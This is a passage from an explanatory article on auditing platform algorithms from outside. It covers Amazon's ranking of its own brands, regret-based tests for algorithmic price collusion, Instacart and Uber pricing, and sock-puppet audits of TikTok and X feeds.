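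The other comparison matched Amazon Basics products with similar store-brand products from independent sellers. After adjustment, the Amazon products were 46 to 50 percent less visible in the unpaid results. In sponsored results, they were 2.9 times as visible as their rivals. Jürgensmeier and Skiera speculate that Amazon may hold back products that carry its name to avoid criticism, and make up for it with advertising. Their version of the sales test also gave no sign of favoritism, and it found a significant disadvantage only in France.

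Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in country, year and comparison group, but the choice of what to adjust for may matter more. Jürgensmeier and Skiera compared products with equal sales ranks, while Farronato and colleagues had no sales data. Researchers who don't adjust for sales may mistake popularity for favoritism, but adjusting for sales can hide favoritism, because a product that Amazon pushes up the page will sell more and then seem to deserve its place. Amazon Basics products sold better than their matched rivals and had 4.5 times as many reviews. If earlier promotion helped produce those advantages, the adjustment removed some of the favoritism the researchers were trying to measure, though the amount cannot be determined from either study.

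Even clear evidence that Amazon boosts its own brands would not show that it puts its interests above its customers'. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025), the researchers used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some shoppers at random, then used the shoppers' choices to model other changes. In the model, moving the brands down to the positions that their features or average appeal would justify slightly reduced consumer surplus, because a sizable group of shoppers particularly liked these brands and benefited from finding them easily. The participants were frequent Amazon customers who shopped on a computer, and the experiment measured only short-term effects. One of the researchers joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the analysis.

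### A change in the ranking

Detecting a change in how a platform treats its own products is easier than judging whether the treatment was fair to begin with. Amazon's brands may deserve a high rank because they appeal to shoppers in ways outsiders can't observe, but that appeal is unlikely to disappear in a few weeks. If their rank suddenly falls while the products stay the same, Amazon has probably changed its ranking rule.

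*Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (Waldfogel, 2024) found that the ranking advantage of Amazon's own brands shrank in October 2023. The study ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024, collecting more than 8 million listings. At first, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 positions higher than other products with similar features. The gap then fell to about 20, while the positions of other major brands hardly moved. About a quarter of the change came from lower positions for the same products, and the rest came from Amazon's choice of which products to include in the first three pages of results.

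The timing suggests a response to regulators. In September 2023 the European Union had designated Amazon a gatekeeper under its Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from favoring their own products in rankings. That month the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, sued Amazon, alleging among other things that it ranked its own products above ones it knew to be better. Rankings alone can't be used to test what Amazon knew. The fall was similar in Europe, the United States and elsewhere, so the change was not limited to where the European law applied.

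According to press reports, Amazon was also cutting back its own brands around that time. Waldfogel allowed for this by checking products that remained on sale, and found that Amazon included fewer of them in its results. But a retailer losing interest in its own brands might promote the remaining ones less for commercial reasons, so the data do not prove that regulators caused the change.

In March 2024 Amazon stated that its ranking models did not distinguish between its own products and other sellers'. If that was true, and the new ranking was neutral, then the old one had favored Amazon's brands. But the old ranking may instead have reflected what customers wanted, in which case the new one holds Amazon's brands back. Waldfogel's evidence shows that the weight on Amazon's brands changed, but not which weight was right.

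### What should the legal ban measure?

The Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products more favorably than "similar" products from other companies, so what the rule prohibits depends on what counts as similar. On one reading, the ranking must ignore who owns a product. *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) argues that this reading is too crude, because buyers may have good reasons to prefer the platform's version, such as reliable delivery, that the product's other recorded features do not capture.

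Haupt proposes that a marketplace may consider a product's ownership in ranking it only to predict what customers will do. Suppose a search for batteries returns Amazon's pack and a rival's. If each pack would sell to 4 percent of customers when ranked first, Amazon must not use ownership to choose between them. If Amazon's would sell to 5 percent and the rival's to 4 percent, Amazon may rank its own first. A higher profit margin on Amazon's pack would not justify ranking it first. In the terms of Reimers and Waldfogel's model, ownership may enter through δ but not through ψ.

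The prediction has to be causal. Past sales partly reflect past positions, so a platform that used them uncritically could use the effects of past favoritism to justify more of it. Haupt proposes that the platform randomize the order of results in perhaps 0.01 percent of searches and base its predictions on those. The platform would also have to exclude features that closely track ownership, such as "shipped by Amazon", from the ranking formula unless they improve the prediction. Finally, it would have to show that the declared rule reproduces the rankings customers saw.

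This would settle much of the dispute over Amazon's search results, but only with the platform's cooperation, since outsiders can't randomize its rankings or read its predictions. The approach also judges rankings by customers' present behavior. A store-brand battery that gathered thousands of reviews during years of favorable placement may now sell better than its rivals, even from the same position. Under Haupt's definition, the platform could keep ranking it first.

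## What do prices reveal about a pricing algorithm's objective?

A price depends on what the seller wants and what the product costs to supply, and an outsider usually can't see either. Suppose a seller has 100 − p customers when it charges p dollars, and its algorithm charges $60. At least three explanations fit that price.

| What the algorithm maximizes | Unit cost | Price now | Price if cost rises by $6 |
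|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $20 | $60 | $63 |
| Profit plus half of consumer surplus | $40 | $60 | $64 |
| Profit plus all of consumer surplus, which means pricing at cost | $60 | $60 | $66 |

With this demand, consumer surplus is (100 − p)²/2. If c is the unit cost and θ the weight on consumer surplus, the seller maximizes

(p − c)(100 − p) + θ(100 − p)²/2,

and the best price is

p = [100(1 − θ) + c] / (2 − θ).

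A price of $60 therefore implies only that the cost c and the weight θ on buyers' interests satisfy c = 20 + 40θ. Every cost between $20 and $60 fits, each with a different weight. An auditor who knew the cost could calculate the weight, but she can't determine either from the price alone.

A change in cost can give her both θ and the original cost. Under the formula, a seller passes on a fraction 1/(2 − θ) of any cost increase, which is half for the profit maximizer, two-thirds for the seller in the middle row and all of it for the one pricing at cost. If a $6 increase in cost raises the price by $4, then θ is one half and the original cost was $40. She needs to know only how much the cost changed, which is often public, as with a new tax or a rise in the wholesale price of fuel.

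This test can fail if the auditor assumes the wrong demand curve. Suppose the number of customers is really 40 × exp(−(p − 60)/40). This curve also gives 40 customers at $60 and has the same slope there, and at $66 it gives 34.4 customers instead of 34. A profit maximizer facing this curve always charges its cost plus $40, so it would pass on the whole $6, just as a seller pricing at cost would. To tell the two apart, the auditor would have to know how sales respond over a much wider range of prices. She would also have to allow for rivals, because a tax that raises their prices too will shift this seller's demand.

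### An audit for collusion

Competition regulators ask a narrower question, whether sellers' algorithms keep prices above the competitive level. In a well-known simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020), learning algorithms did this without communicating, although each was instructed only to maximize its own profit. Other researchers dispute how often such algorithms really learn to collude. American courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they find collusion illegal, and there is no such evidence when two programs have never exchanged a message.

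Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that looks at one seller's behavior instead. A competitive seller does the best it can given what its rivals charge. If it could have earned noticeably more by charging something else while its rivals' prices stayed the same, it was not doing that. The measure of the missed earnings is calibrated regret:

max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)].

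Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, and xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold in that round at price p. The rule σ replaces each price with another wherever it occurs, for example changing every $66 price to $60. A learning algorithm needs time to find good prices, so the test requires regret to shrink toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

A simpler measure would compare the seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned, but it can fail when a seller has private information. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, rescaled here to dollars, each buyer values each of two products between $0 and $100. Each unit costs seller A $10 and seller B $20, and competition would lead them to charge about $50 and $55. Instead, B charges $66. A can recognize buyers who value both products at $50 or less, and it charges them $30 and everyone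 else $66.

A then earns an average of $17.80 per buyer. The best single price would have earned $17.73, so the simpler measure shows no problem. But A would have earned $1.31 more per buyer if it had charged $60 whenever it charged $66, and calibrated regret measures this loss.

### Estimating regret from a seller's records

The auditor doesn't know what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The test therefore relies on algorithms that vary their prices at random and log the probability of each price, the price drawn and the resulting sales in every round. To estimate sales at a given price, the auditor divides the sales in each round where that price was drawn by its probability in that round, and counts zero for all other rounds. The average over many rounds is an unbiased estimate of sales at that price.

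Suppose that in each of 1,000 rounds, an algorithm charges $60 with probability 0.9 and $50 with probability 0.1. It makes 306 sales in 900 rounds at $60, and 44 sales in 100 rounds at $50. The estimated sales per round are 306/0.9/1,000 = 0.34 at $60 and 44/0.1/1,000 = 0.44 at $50.

If the unit cost is $10, the higher price of $60 earns $50 × 0.34 = $17.00 per round and the lower price of $50 earns $40 × 0.44 = $17.60. The algorithm charged the higher price in nine rounds out of ten, earning 60 cents less each time, so its average regret is 54 cents per round. If the unit cost is $16, both prices earn $14.96 per round and the regret is zero.

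Regulators seldom know a seller's exact cost, so the test uses whichever cost in an allowed range is most favorable to the seller. Passing therefore shows only that the seller's prices would have been competitive for some cost in that range, which Hartline and colleagues call plausible non-collusion. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. Hartline and colleagues accept both limitations because a regulator who cannot know what sellers are thinking also faces them when people set the prices.

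Before deciding, the auditor adds a margin of error to the estimate. This margin is larger when the algorithm seldom tries some of its prices. With ten possible prices up to $100, each charged at least 1 percent of the time, a tolerated regret of $1 per round and 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 170 billion rounds, which is too many for most shops. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) nevertheless recommends this kind of audit as a basis for regulation because it requires no access to source code.

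### What if the seller never tries some prices?

The original test works only if every price has some chance of appearing in every round, but a shop may always charge $2.99 and never $3.00. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) removed this requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* by measuring pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the records. Sales normally do not rise with price, so the auditor assumes an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes every buyer would have bought.

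This barely affects the shop, because sales at $3.00 can hardly differ from those at $2.99. It matters much more for the seller that tried only $50 and $60. If that seller could also have charged $70, the auditor has to assume that it would have lost no customers at that price, and at a cost of $10 its estimated regret jumps to more than $3 per round. The seller has to collect the evidence that its prices were good.

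The 2025 paper also simulated an audit by a regulator that knows little about costs. It used the same market as the earlier example, with a standard learning algorithm setting each seller's price for a million rounds, and ran the simulation 100 times. In most runs, the sellers settled at $60 and $65, above the highest competitive prices of $50 and $55. Using seller A's true cost of $10, the audit estimated the seller's regret at about $1.20 per round, twice the example threshold of 60 cents. When the regulator allowed for costs as high as $30, the estimate fell to about 30 cents and seller A passed, because $60 is close to what an honest competitor with a cost of $30 would charge given the rival's price.

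So an auditor with a complete record of prices and sales can still miss collusion because of the ambiguity described at the start of this section. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating what the seller's costs could reasonably be, and suggest that vendors of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter.

### What failing the audit proves

A seller fails the audit if it has not shown that its prices were close to its best response for any cost the regulator considers plausible. The seller may have colluded, but its algorithm may also have chosen prices poorly or tried too few alternatives to show that it chose well. The audit can even penalize low prices, since a new seller that undercuts competitors to win customers gives up current profit. Hartline and colleagues concede that an algorithm can fail without colluding, but they argue that a law could reasonably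 require every seller to use a good algorithm, because ones that can pass already exist.

That argument supports a rule of conduct but does not establish what the seller intended. Suppose a seller tosses a coin to decide whether to run a colluding algorithm or a competitive one. If the toss selects the competitive one, the seller passes the audit, which evaluates only the prices, not the plan behind them. Conversely, the algorithms in the simulation reached high prices although nobody had told them to collude.

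Failing a regret test doesn't identify the algorithm's objective either. The test holds rivals' prices fixed, so it counts against a seller that raises a price because it expects rivals to follow, as the Federal Trade Commission alleges Amazon did with an algorithm called Project Nessie. Such a seller may be maximizing only its own profit, but over more than one round.

An auditor who can query the algorithms directly could look for the strategy itself. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) assume that the auditor can freeze each firm's pricing policy and test how it would respond to any set of prices. The auditor then maps which prices lead to which. In their simulations, some features of this map, such as how many paths run through a single point, correlated strongly with profits above the competitive level. The map is better evidence of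 rewards and punishments than a regret score, but building it requires the firms' cooperation or a legal order.

### Fuel and rents

German petrol stations are a good place to look for these effects because outsiders can estimate each station's margin using public wholesale fuel prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened when stations began using pricing software. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behavior, such as how often a station changed its prices. In places with two competing stations, margins rose by about 28 percent when both appeared to have adopted the software, but did not rise when only one had. Margins also did not rise at stations with no local competitor.

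This pattern suggests that competition weakened, rather than that the software simply estimated demand better, since better estimates should have helped a station without rivals too. But the data fit both software that maximizes the two stations' joint profit and two separate programs that each maximize their own station's profit and have learned that the rival soon matches a price cut. If Assad and colleagues misclassified any stations, the size of the effect is less certain.

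In 2024, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells pricing software to American landlords. Hartline and colleagues write that the case rested on the claim that the software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. The government therefore did not have to infer an objective from rents. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a settlement that limits its use of competitors' non-public data.

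### Instacart's price experiments

Prices for the same product can also differ between customers. In December 2025 Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published an investigation of Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. They had 437 volunteers in four cities check the same items from the same stores at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and some had five. The gap between an item's highest and lowest price averaged 13 percent and reached 23 percent.

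Having the volunteers check prices at the same time was the most useful part of the design, because it largely ruled out changes in cost or demand as explanations for the gaps. The main remaining explanations are random experiments, in which the seller shows customers different prices to learn how sales respond, and personal targeting, in which the seller sets each customer's price based on what it knows about them. Instacart said its tests were random and did not use personal data. Later that month, it ended tests of item prices on its service.

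A single round of shopping can't easily distinguish personalized pricing from a randomized price test. If prices are assigned at random, a customer's income or shopping history should not predict the price, but checking this requires much more data about the volunteers than the prices they were shown. Checking whether the same people get high prices again the next week isn't enough either, because experimenters often keep each person in the same group for the length of a test.

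Even proof that the price tests were random would not show what the algorithm optimizes. A retailer can use the results to maximize profit, sales or the number of customers who come back, and shoppers never see which metric it uses to decide what to launch.

### Uber's fares and drivers' pay

Uber sets two prices for every trip, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. In Britain it used to keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20 percent and later 25 percent, so the driver's pay rose with the fare. In February 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing", under which the fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip.

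Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied the change with data from Uber's own systems. European and British law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to combine the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

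| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including waiting time, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, excluding waiting time, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

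The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. The last row compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, with the period from March 2023 to October 2024.

Uber's average share stayed the same while its takings rose because it kept a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. Suppose two trips cost £10 and £40. At a flat 25 percent, Uber keeps £12.50. If it keeps 10 percent of the first fare and 40 percent of the second, its average share is still 25 percent, but it keeps £17. This may be why Uber disputes the study's findings. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the company said it did not recognize the study's figures and that its average percentage had been stable for years. Uber also calculates its share differently, subtracting discounts to passengers and some fees.

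The new shares follow directly from the new pricing rule, but the rule may not have caused the fall in pay. Binns and colleagues say they could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Their volunteers had also signed up with a group that campaigns against Uber's practices, and may have had worse experiences than most drivers. Among the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and the full year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

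The researchers also tested whether pay had become harder to predict. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far less accurately than guessing the average would have. They attribute this to dynamic pricing, but a model trained on 2017 trips explained 79 percent of the variation in 2023 pay, so some of the failure probably comes from an unstable model. A model trained on 2023 trips explained 89 percent of the variation in 2024 pay, so one can forecast what the new system pays without knowing what it maximizes.

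The trip data fit at least three objectives. Uber may be maximizing the gap between what passengers will pay and what drivers will accept, which fits its larger share of expensive fares. It may be balancing supply and demand, which is the reason it gave for variable commissions, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*. On some trips the driver received more than the passenger paid, which would make sense if Uber raises pay for trips that drivers tend to refuse. Uber may also be maximizing long-run profit, in which case it would accept losses on some trips to keep passengers from leaving. Drivers spent more time waiting for work after the change, which is slight evidence against balancing, though Uber had also taken on many new drivers.

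The third possibility is that Uber tailors offers to individual drivers. The best evidence is a statement to investors, quoted by Binns and colleagues, in which Uber's chief executive said the focus was on targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and "behavioral patterns". The widening gap between drivers who gained and drivers who lost fits that statement, but it could also come from differences in where they worked and which trips they accepted. A better test would compare the pay that Uber offers several drivers for the same trip at the same moment. If the offers differed even among drivers equally far from the passenger, supply and demand alone would not explain the difference well, but random experiments still could.

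In November 2025, Worker Info Exchange International formally demanded that Uber stop using dynamic pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025). TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports that the group filed a collective claim at the Amsterdam District Court in September 2026 for drivers in seven countries. The lawsuit alleges that Uber's pay-setting system has breached privacy laws and pushed down drivers' earnings (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*).

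Oxera, an economics consultancy that the claimants hired, estimated that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and affected Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022. Its estimate of the fall in British hourly pay, £3.44 after inflation, is close to the £3.14 that Binns and colleagues found, although Worker Info Exchange was involved in both studies. The claim rests mainly on European data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. On that ground, the drivers would have to show that an algorithm set their pay and that this significantly affected them, but not what the algorithm was maximizing.

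## What can sock-puppet accounts show about a feed?

An auditor can test a feed by opening two accounts, using them differently and comparing what the platform shows each one. She doesn't have to wait for a tax or a cost to change, as auditors who study prices often do. Researchers call such test accounts sock puppets. The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 of them on TikTok for a 2021 investigation.

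Researchers can use sock-puppet accounts to measure how a feed responds to something about a user, such as a search, a skipped video or a stated age. That response is part of the system's policy, and several objectives could produce it.

### An audit from start to finish

For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 accounts to see whether TikTok's feed draws people toward polarizing subjects. They assigned most accounts one side of one subject (US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory). All the accounts had ages between 18 and 24 and connected through a server in the United States, so neither age nor country could explain a difference between subjects.

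In a similar audit, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) found that some of the servers they used to fake locations were not in the advertised country. They suspect this helped TikTok detect the 20 accounts it banned during or after the study.

To train an account, Pecher and colleagues had it search for its subject, watch 25 suitable videos to the end, and like and bookmark them. After a day's wait, the account browsed the For You page, TikTok's main feed, for up to an hour a day over nine or 15 days. A language model classified each video as suitable or unsuitable for the account, based on the video's description and a transcript of its soundtrack. The account watched, liked and bookmarked suitable videos and skipped the others after a second or two. For most accounts, cooking videos also counted as suitable, which gave the researchers a neutral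 subject for comparison.

Training can fail without the auditor noticing. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) tested whether left-leaning and right-leaning accounts see different comments under the same video. In a pilot, watching partisan videos was not enough to give an account a partisan feed, so they also had the accounts search for partisan channels by name. Even then, only 17 of 20 accounts received feeds that leaned the intended way. Yan and Wu dropped the other three and found that the two sides saw largely the same comments, though in a different order under some videos. If they had not checked the accounts' feeds, the comments might have been alike only because TikTok had not inferred the accounts' leanings.

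The platform may also fail to register an action that the account appears to have taken. Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to get TikTok's records of their accounts. The records matched what the accounts had watched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through TikTok's website, while actions taken in the app were recorded. An auditor using the website might conclude that likes have little effect on the feed, when in fact TikTok never registered them. Pecher and colleagues used the website too, so their accounts may have influenced the feed mainly through what they watched.

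The 68 accounts came across more than 80,000 different videos, too many to label by hand, so the researchers also used the language model's decisions as their data. On 350 videos the researchers had labeled, the model correctly identified the subject at least 95 percent of the time and the side taken at least 90 percent. But the researchers had found those videos through TikTok's search, which may have favored clear-cut examples.

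The last step is to compare accounts. Some of them should behave identically, because feeds are partly random. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two new accounts that did the same things, the hashtags on their videos overlapped by only 10 percent on average. An auditor can therefore attribute a difference between a trained account and a control account to the training only if it is larger than the difference between two control accounts. If the platform also offers a chronological feed, the auditor can use it as a baseline to measure amplification, which is how much more of some content the ranked feed shows.

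### Changing a signal while holding behavior fixed

Older and younger people use social media differently, so comparing their feeds mixes the platform's response to age with its response to behavior. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two on X by having a language model with fixed instructions operate the accounts.

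The researchers wrote 14 personas, each combining demographic traits with one of the political types that the Pew Research Center uses to classify Americans. The model GPT-4o received the persona and each post, and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. They planned 80 accounts per persona, in four groups of 20. One group's profiles matched the persona, and each of the other groups changed one trait that X could see or infer: location, age or gender. For example, an account could act like a 25-year-old while its profile gave its age as 55.

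The quantity they estimate is

Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π].

Here π is the account's rule of behavior, not the feed's. S is the signal X receives, Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, and E is the average over everything that might happen to such an account. The account's actions can change even though its rule is fixed. If an older profile leads X to show different posts, the account will react to those posts, and X will respond to the reactions. Δ includes all of these effects.

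Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts, but many failed verification during setup, and 826 ran. From November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28, these accounts recorded more than 200,000 exposures, each a post shown to an account. Every account split its sessions evenly between X's ranked For You feed and chronological Following feed.

On average across all personas, changing location, age or gender made little difference to what For You added. Of the 18 average effects (three signals for each of six kinds of content), two reached the usual threshold for significance, about one more than expected by chance, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. Within single personas, however, 26 of 252 effects reached the threshold, about twice as many as expected by chance, and joint tests found some response to the signals for every kind of content.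 Morosini and colleagues conclude that the same signal can shift a feed in opposite directions for different kinds of user, so the effects cancel in the average.

They call the persona-level analysis exploratory, and with about 15 working accounts per group, it can't reliably show which personas X treats differently. The weak average result for gender is also ambiguous because the accounts indicated gender only through their display names. X may have inferred gender but not used it, or may not have inferred it at all.

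### What the For You feed amplified

Comparing the two feeds gave clearer results. Amplification here is the share of a given kind of post in For You, divided by its share in Following, minus one.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
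| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (unclear) | −1.4% (unclear) | −17.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (unclear) |

"Unclear" marks estimates whose margin of error includes zero. A large percentage increase can be a small change in the feed itself. Toxic posts rose from 3.9 to about 5.4 percent of the feed, or three more in every 200 posts, and right-leaning posts rose from 14.9 to about 18.4 percent.

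Errors by the software that labels the posts probably shrink such ratios. Suppose 2 percent of posts in one feed and 4 percent in the other are toxic, and a classifier catches 80 percent of toxic posts but also flags 2 percent of harmless ones. It will label 3.56 and 5.12 percent of posts as toxic, so a doubling looks like an increase of 44 percent. Errors that occur mostly on posts using one political side's vocabulary are worse, because they can make the feeds appear to differ politically when they don't.

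Here too, the chronological baseline may reflect some of the platform's influence, because each persona chose whom to follow from a page of accounts that X suggested. Eight of the 14 personas leaned left, but across all 14, the Following feeds contained on average more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones. If X's suggestions contributed to this imbalance, comparing the two feeds understates X's influence.

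### Preference, engagement or supply?

X may have given right-leaning posts extra weight, which could explain the figures in the table. But a feed that ranked only by engagement could produce the same figures if those posts drew more reactions.

The accounts' habits make this more plausible. In about 243,000 decisions, GPT-4o opened the replies to 57 percent of posts, liked 6 percent and followed an author only 13 times. Most people don't use X this way. If left-leaning personas opened the replies to posts that annoyed them, a feed that counted opened replies as interest would have shown them more such posts. That could explain why toxic posts increased so much for them. Real left-leaning users might scroll past those posts, so their feeds could change differently.

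The two feeds also drew on different posts, since only For You includes accounts the user doesn't follow. Morosini and colleagues note that their ratios therefore measure the whole effect of switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone. Suppose half of the posts in For You came from accounts the user doesn't follow, and 22 percent of those accounts' posts leaned right. A feed that picked posts at random within each half would then be about 18.4 percent right-leaning, which matches the observed share.

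To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would have to compare posts that were available to the same account at the same time, then compare only those with the same predicted engagement for that account.

| Explanation | Among all available posts | Among available posts with equal predicted engagement |
|---|---|---|
| X prefers right-leaning posts | Right-leaning posts rank higher | Right-leaning posts still rank higher |
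| X ranks by engagement | Right-leaning posts rank higher | No difference |
| More right-leaning posts are available | No difference | No difference |

She can do part of this from outside. If she considers only posts by accounts the user follows, the Following feed shows her what was available. But she can't see X's engagement predictions, and public counts of likes and replies are a poor substitute.

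Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) came close to this comparison in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, using the paired feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected from real Twitter users in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts reached more participants through Twitter's ranking than through chronological order, and left-leaning accounts reached fewer. The researchers then adjusted for other differences between accounts, including how agitating their posts were, whether they were verified, and whether Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had replied to or retweeted them. After these adjustments, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts were still at a disadvantage.

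Engagement explains the first result better than political preference does, because accounts with more agitating posts gained reach whatever their politics. The adjustment for Musk is harder to interpret because it could have removed a political preference that entered the ranking through him. This could have happened if Twitter's ranking favored accounts that its owner noticed. His own posts reached 94 of 376 participants when feeds were in chronological order and 179 under Twitter's ranking, and he interacted with right-leaning accounts about twice as often as their number would predict. The loss for left-leaning accounts remains unexplained.

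### How TikTok's feed responds to interests

Pecher and colleagues' accounts received very different feeds depending on the subject they were trained on. For each subject, the table gives the number of videos on that subject that eight accounts saw over 15 days, after training on it alone.

| Subject | Videos shown |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
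| Climate change | 6 |

For the last three subjects, cooking videos eventually dominated the feed. When the researchers trained accounts on both cooking and a polarizing subject, cooking dominated from early on, even when the other subject was politics.

A company that wanted to steer people away from misinformation might build a feed like this. But the accounts also watched every cooking video to the end, so a feed that repeats what people watch could have produced the same result. If cooking videos are more plentiful, the feed will show more of them at first, the accounts will watch them to the end, and the feed will then show still more. Pecher and colleagues doubt that supply is the whole explanation, because the most common hashtags for vaccines and for US politics have each been used about 20 to 30 million times. This weakens the simplest version of the supply explanation, but hashtag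 counts don't show how many recent, watchable videos TikTok had to choose from, or how many its moderators had removed.

Four more accounts watched political videos from both sides equally. On a scale from 1 (only right-leaning videos) to −1 (only left-leaning ones), their feeds started at about −0.7 and drifted to about −0.8. Pecher and colleagues cite earlier research that found TikTok pushing users to the right around the 2024 election. A fixed political preference doesn't explain both results well. Changes in the news, in what people were posting or in TikTok's system explain them better, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States during the audit may have contributed.

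A feed can even show an account less of what it has watched. In *Empire Amplifier* (2026), Escher, Yrysov and colleagues studied YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, where many parents fear that it teaches their children Russian. Research assistants in Bishkek labeled the languages in 10,741 videos. Accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons were likely to see fewer Kyrgyz videos than new accounts were. The cartoons may have marked the viewer as a child, and most of the popular children's videos may have been in Russian, which would produce this result even if YouTube did not penalize Kyrgyz videos.

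### Testing TikTok's controls with cloned accounts

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) cloned trained TikTok accounts to find out how well users can remove a subject from their feeds. They recorded the messages that TikTok's app sent while one account watched and skipped videos, then sent the same messages on behalf of new accounts. In a test, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than fresh accounts did. Auditors can use clones to try different actions on accounts with the same history.

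For accounts trained on cooking, fitness or sports betting, that subject soon made up 38 to 45 percent of their videos, compared with 1.5 to 8.5 percent for untrained accounts. Kaplan and colleagues then had clones of the trained accounts reject the subject. In a first test, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16 percent for clones that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for clones that tapped "Not interested". In ten of 15 further runs (five for each subject), tapping the button reduced the subject significantly more than skipping did.

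This result also counts against the idea that TikTok's feed optimizes viewing time alone. The accounts that used the button watched the video first, so their viewing time indicated interest while the button indicated the opposite. A feed based only on viewing time should have shown them more cooking than it showed the accounts that skipped, but TikTok showed them less. This doesn't mean TikTok puts people's wishes ahead of their viewing time, because a company that wanted people to keep watching for years might also honor the button to stop them from leaving.

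Next, some clones resumed watching the subject while their twins kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the clones that resumed watching saw significantly more of it than their twins did.

| Subject (five runs each) | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 | 2 |
| Fitness | 4 | 2 |
| Sports betting | 2 | 1 |

A relapse in the feed could harm someone trying to stop gambling, but it is weak evidence about TikTok's objective, because a feed designed to follow a user's latest choices would also bring the subject back once the user started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues add that real people have many interests and are less persistent than the sock-puppet accounts, so the button may work less well for them.

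### Real users and repeated audits

Researchers can avoid artificial behavior by asking people to donate their data. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues used records that 347 TikTok users had requested from the company in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024). They examined each user's first 1,000 videos for the 220 users with long enough records. They counted a video as personalized if it resembled something in the user's past, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked or watched to the end.

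By this measure, a little over half of the videos were personalized, but some matches happen by chance. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20 percent still matched. They concluded that TikTok used users' interests and actions in 30 to 50 percent of its recommendations. The rest may be TikTok trying out new subjects, or personalization that hashtags don't reveal.

The figure for five bots that liked, followed and skipped at random was 31 percent, well below that for real users. Accounts without consistent tastes evidently get a less personalized feed, so an audit that uses them may underestimate how strongly TikTok responds to people.

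Donated data are more realistic but make causes harder to identify. Vombatkere and colleagues report that liking and following drive personalization. Their evidence is that the users with the most personalized feeds liked 14 percent of their videos, while those with the least personalized feeds liked 3 percent. But a video could count as personalized because it resembled one the user had liked, so people who like more videos would tend to have higher personalization scores even if TikTok ignored likes.

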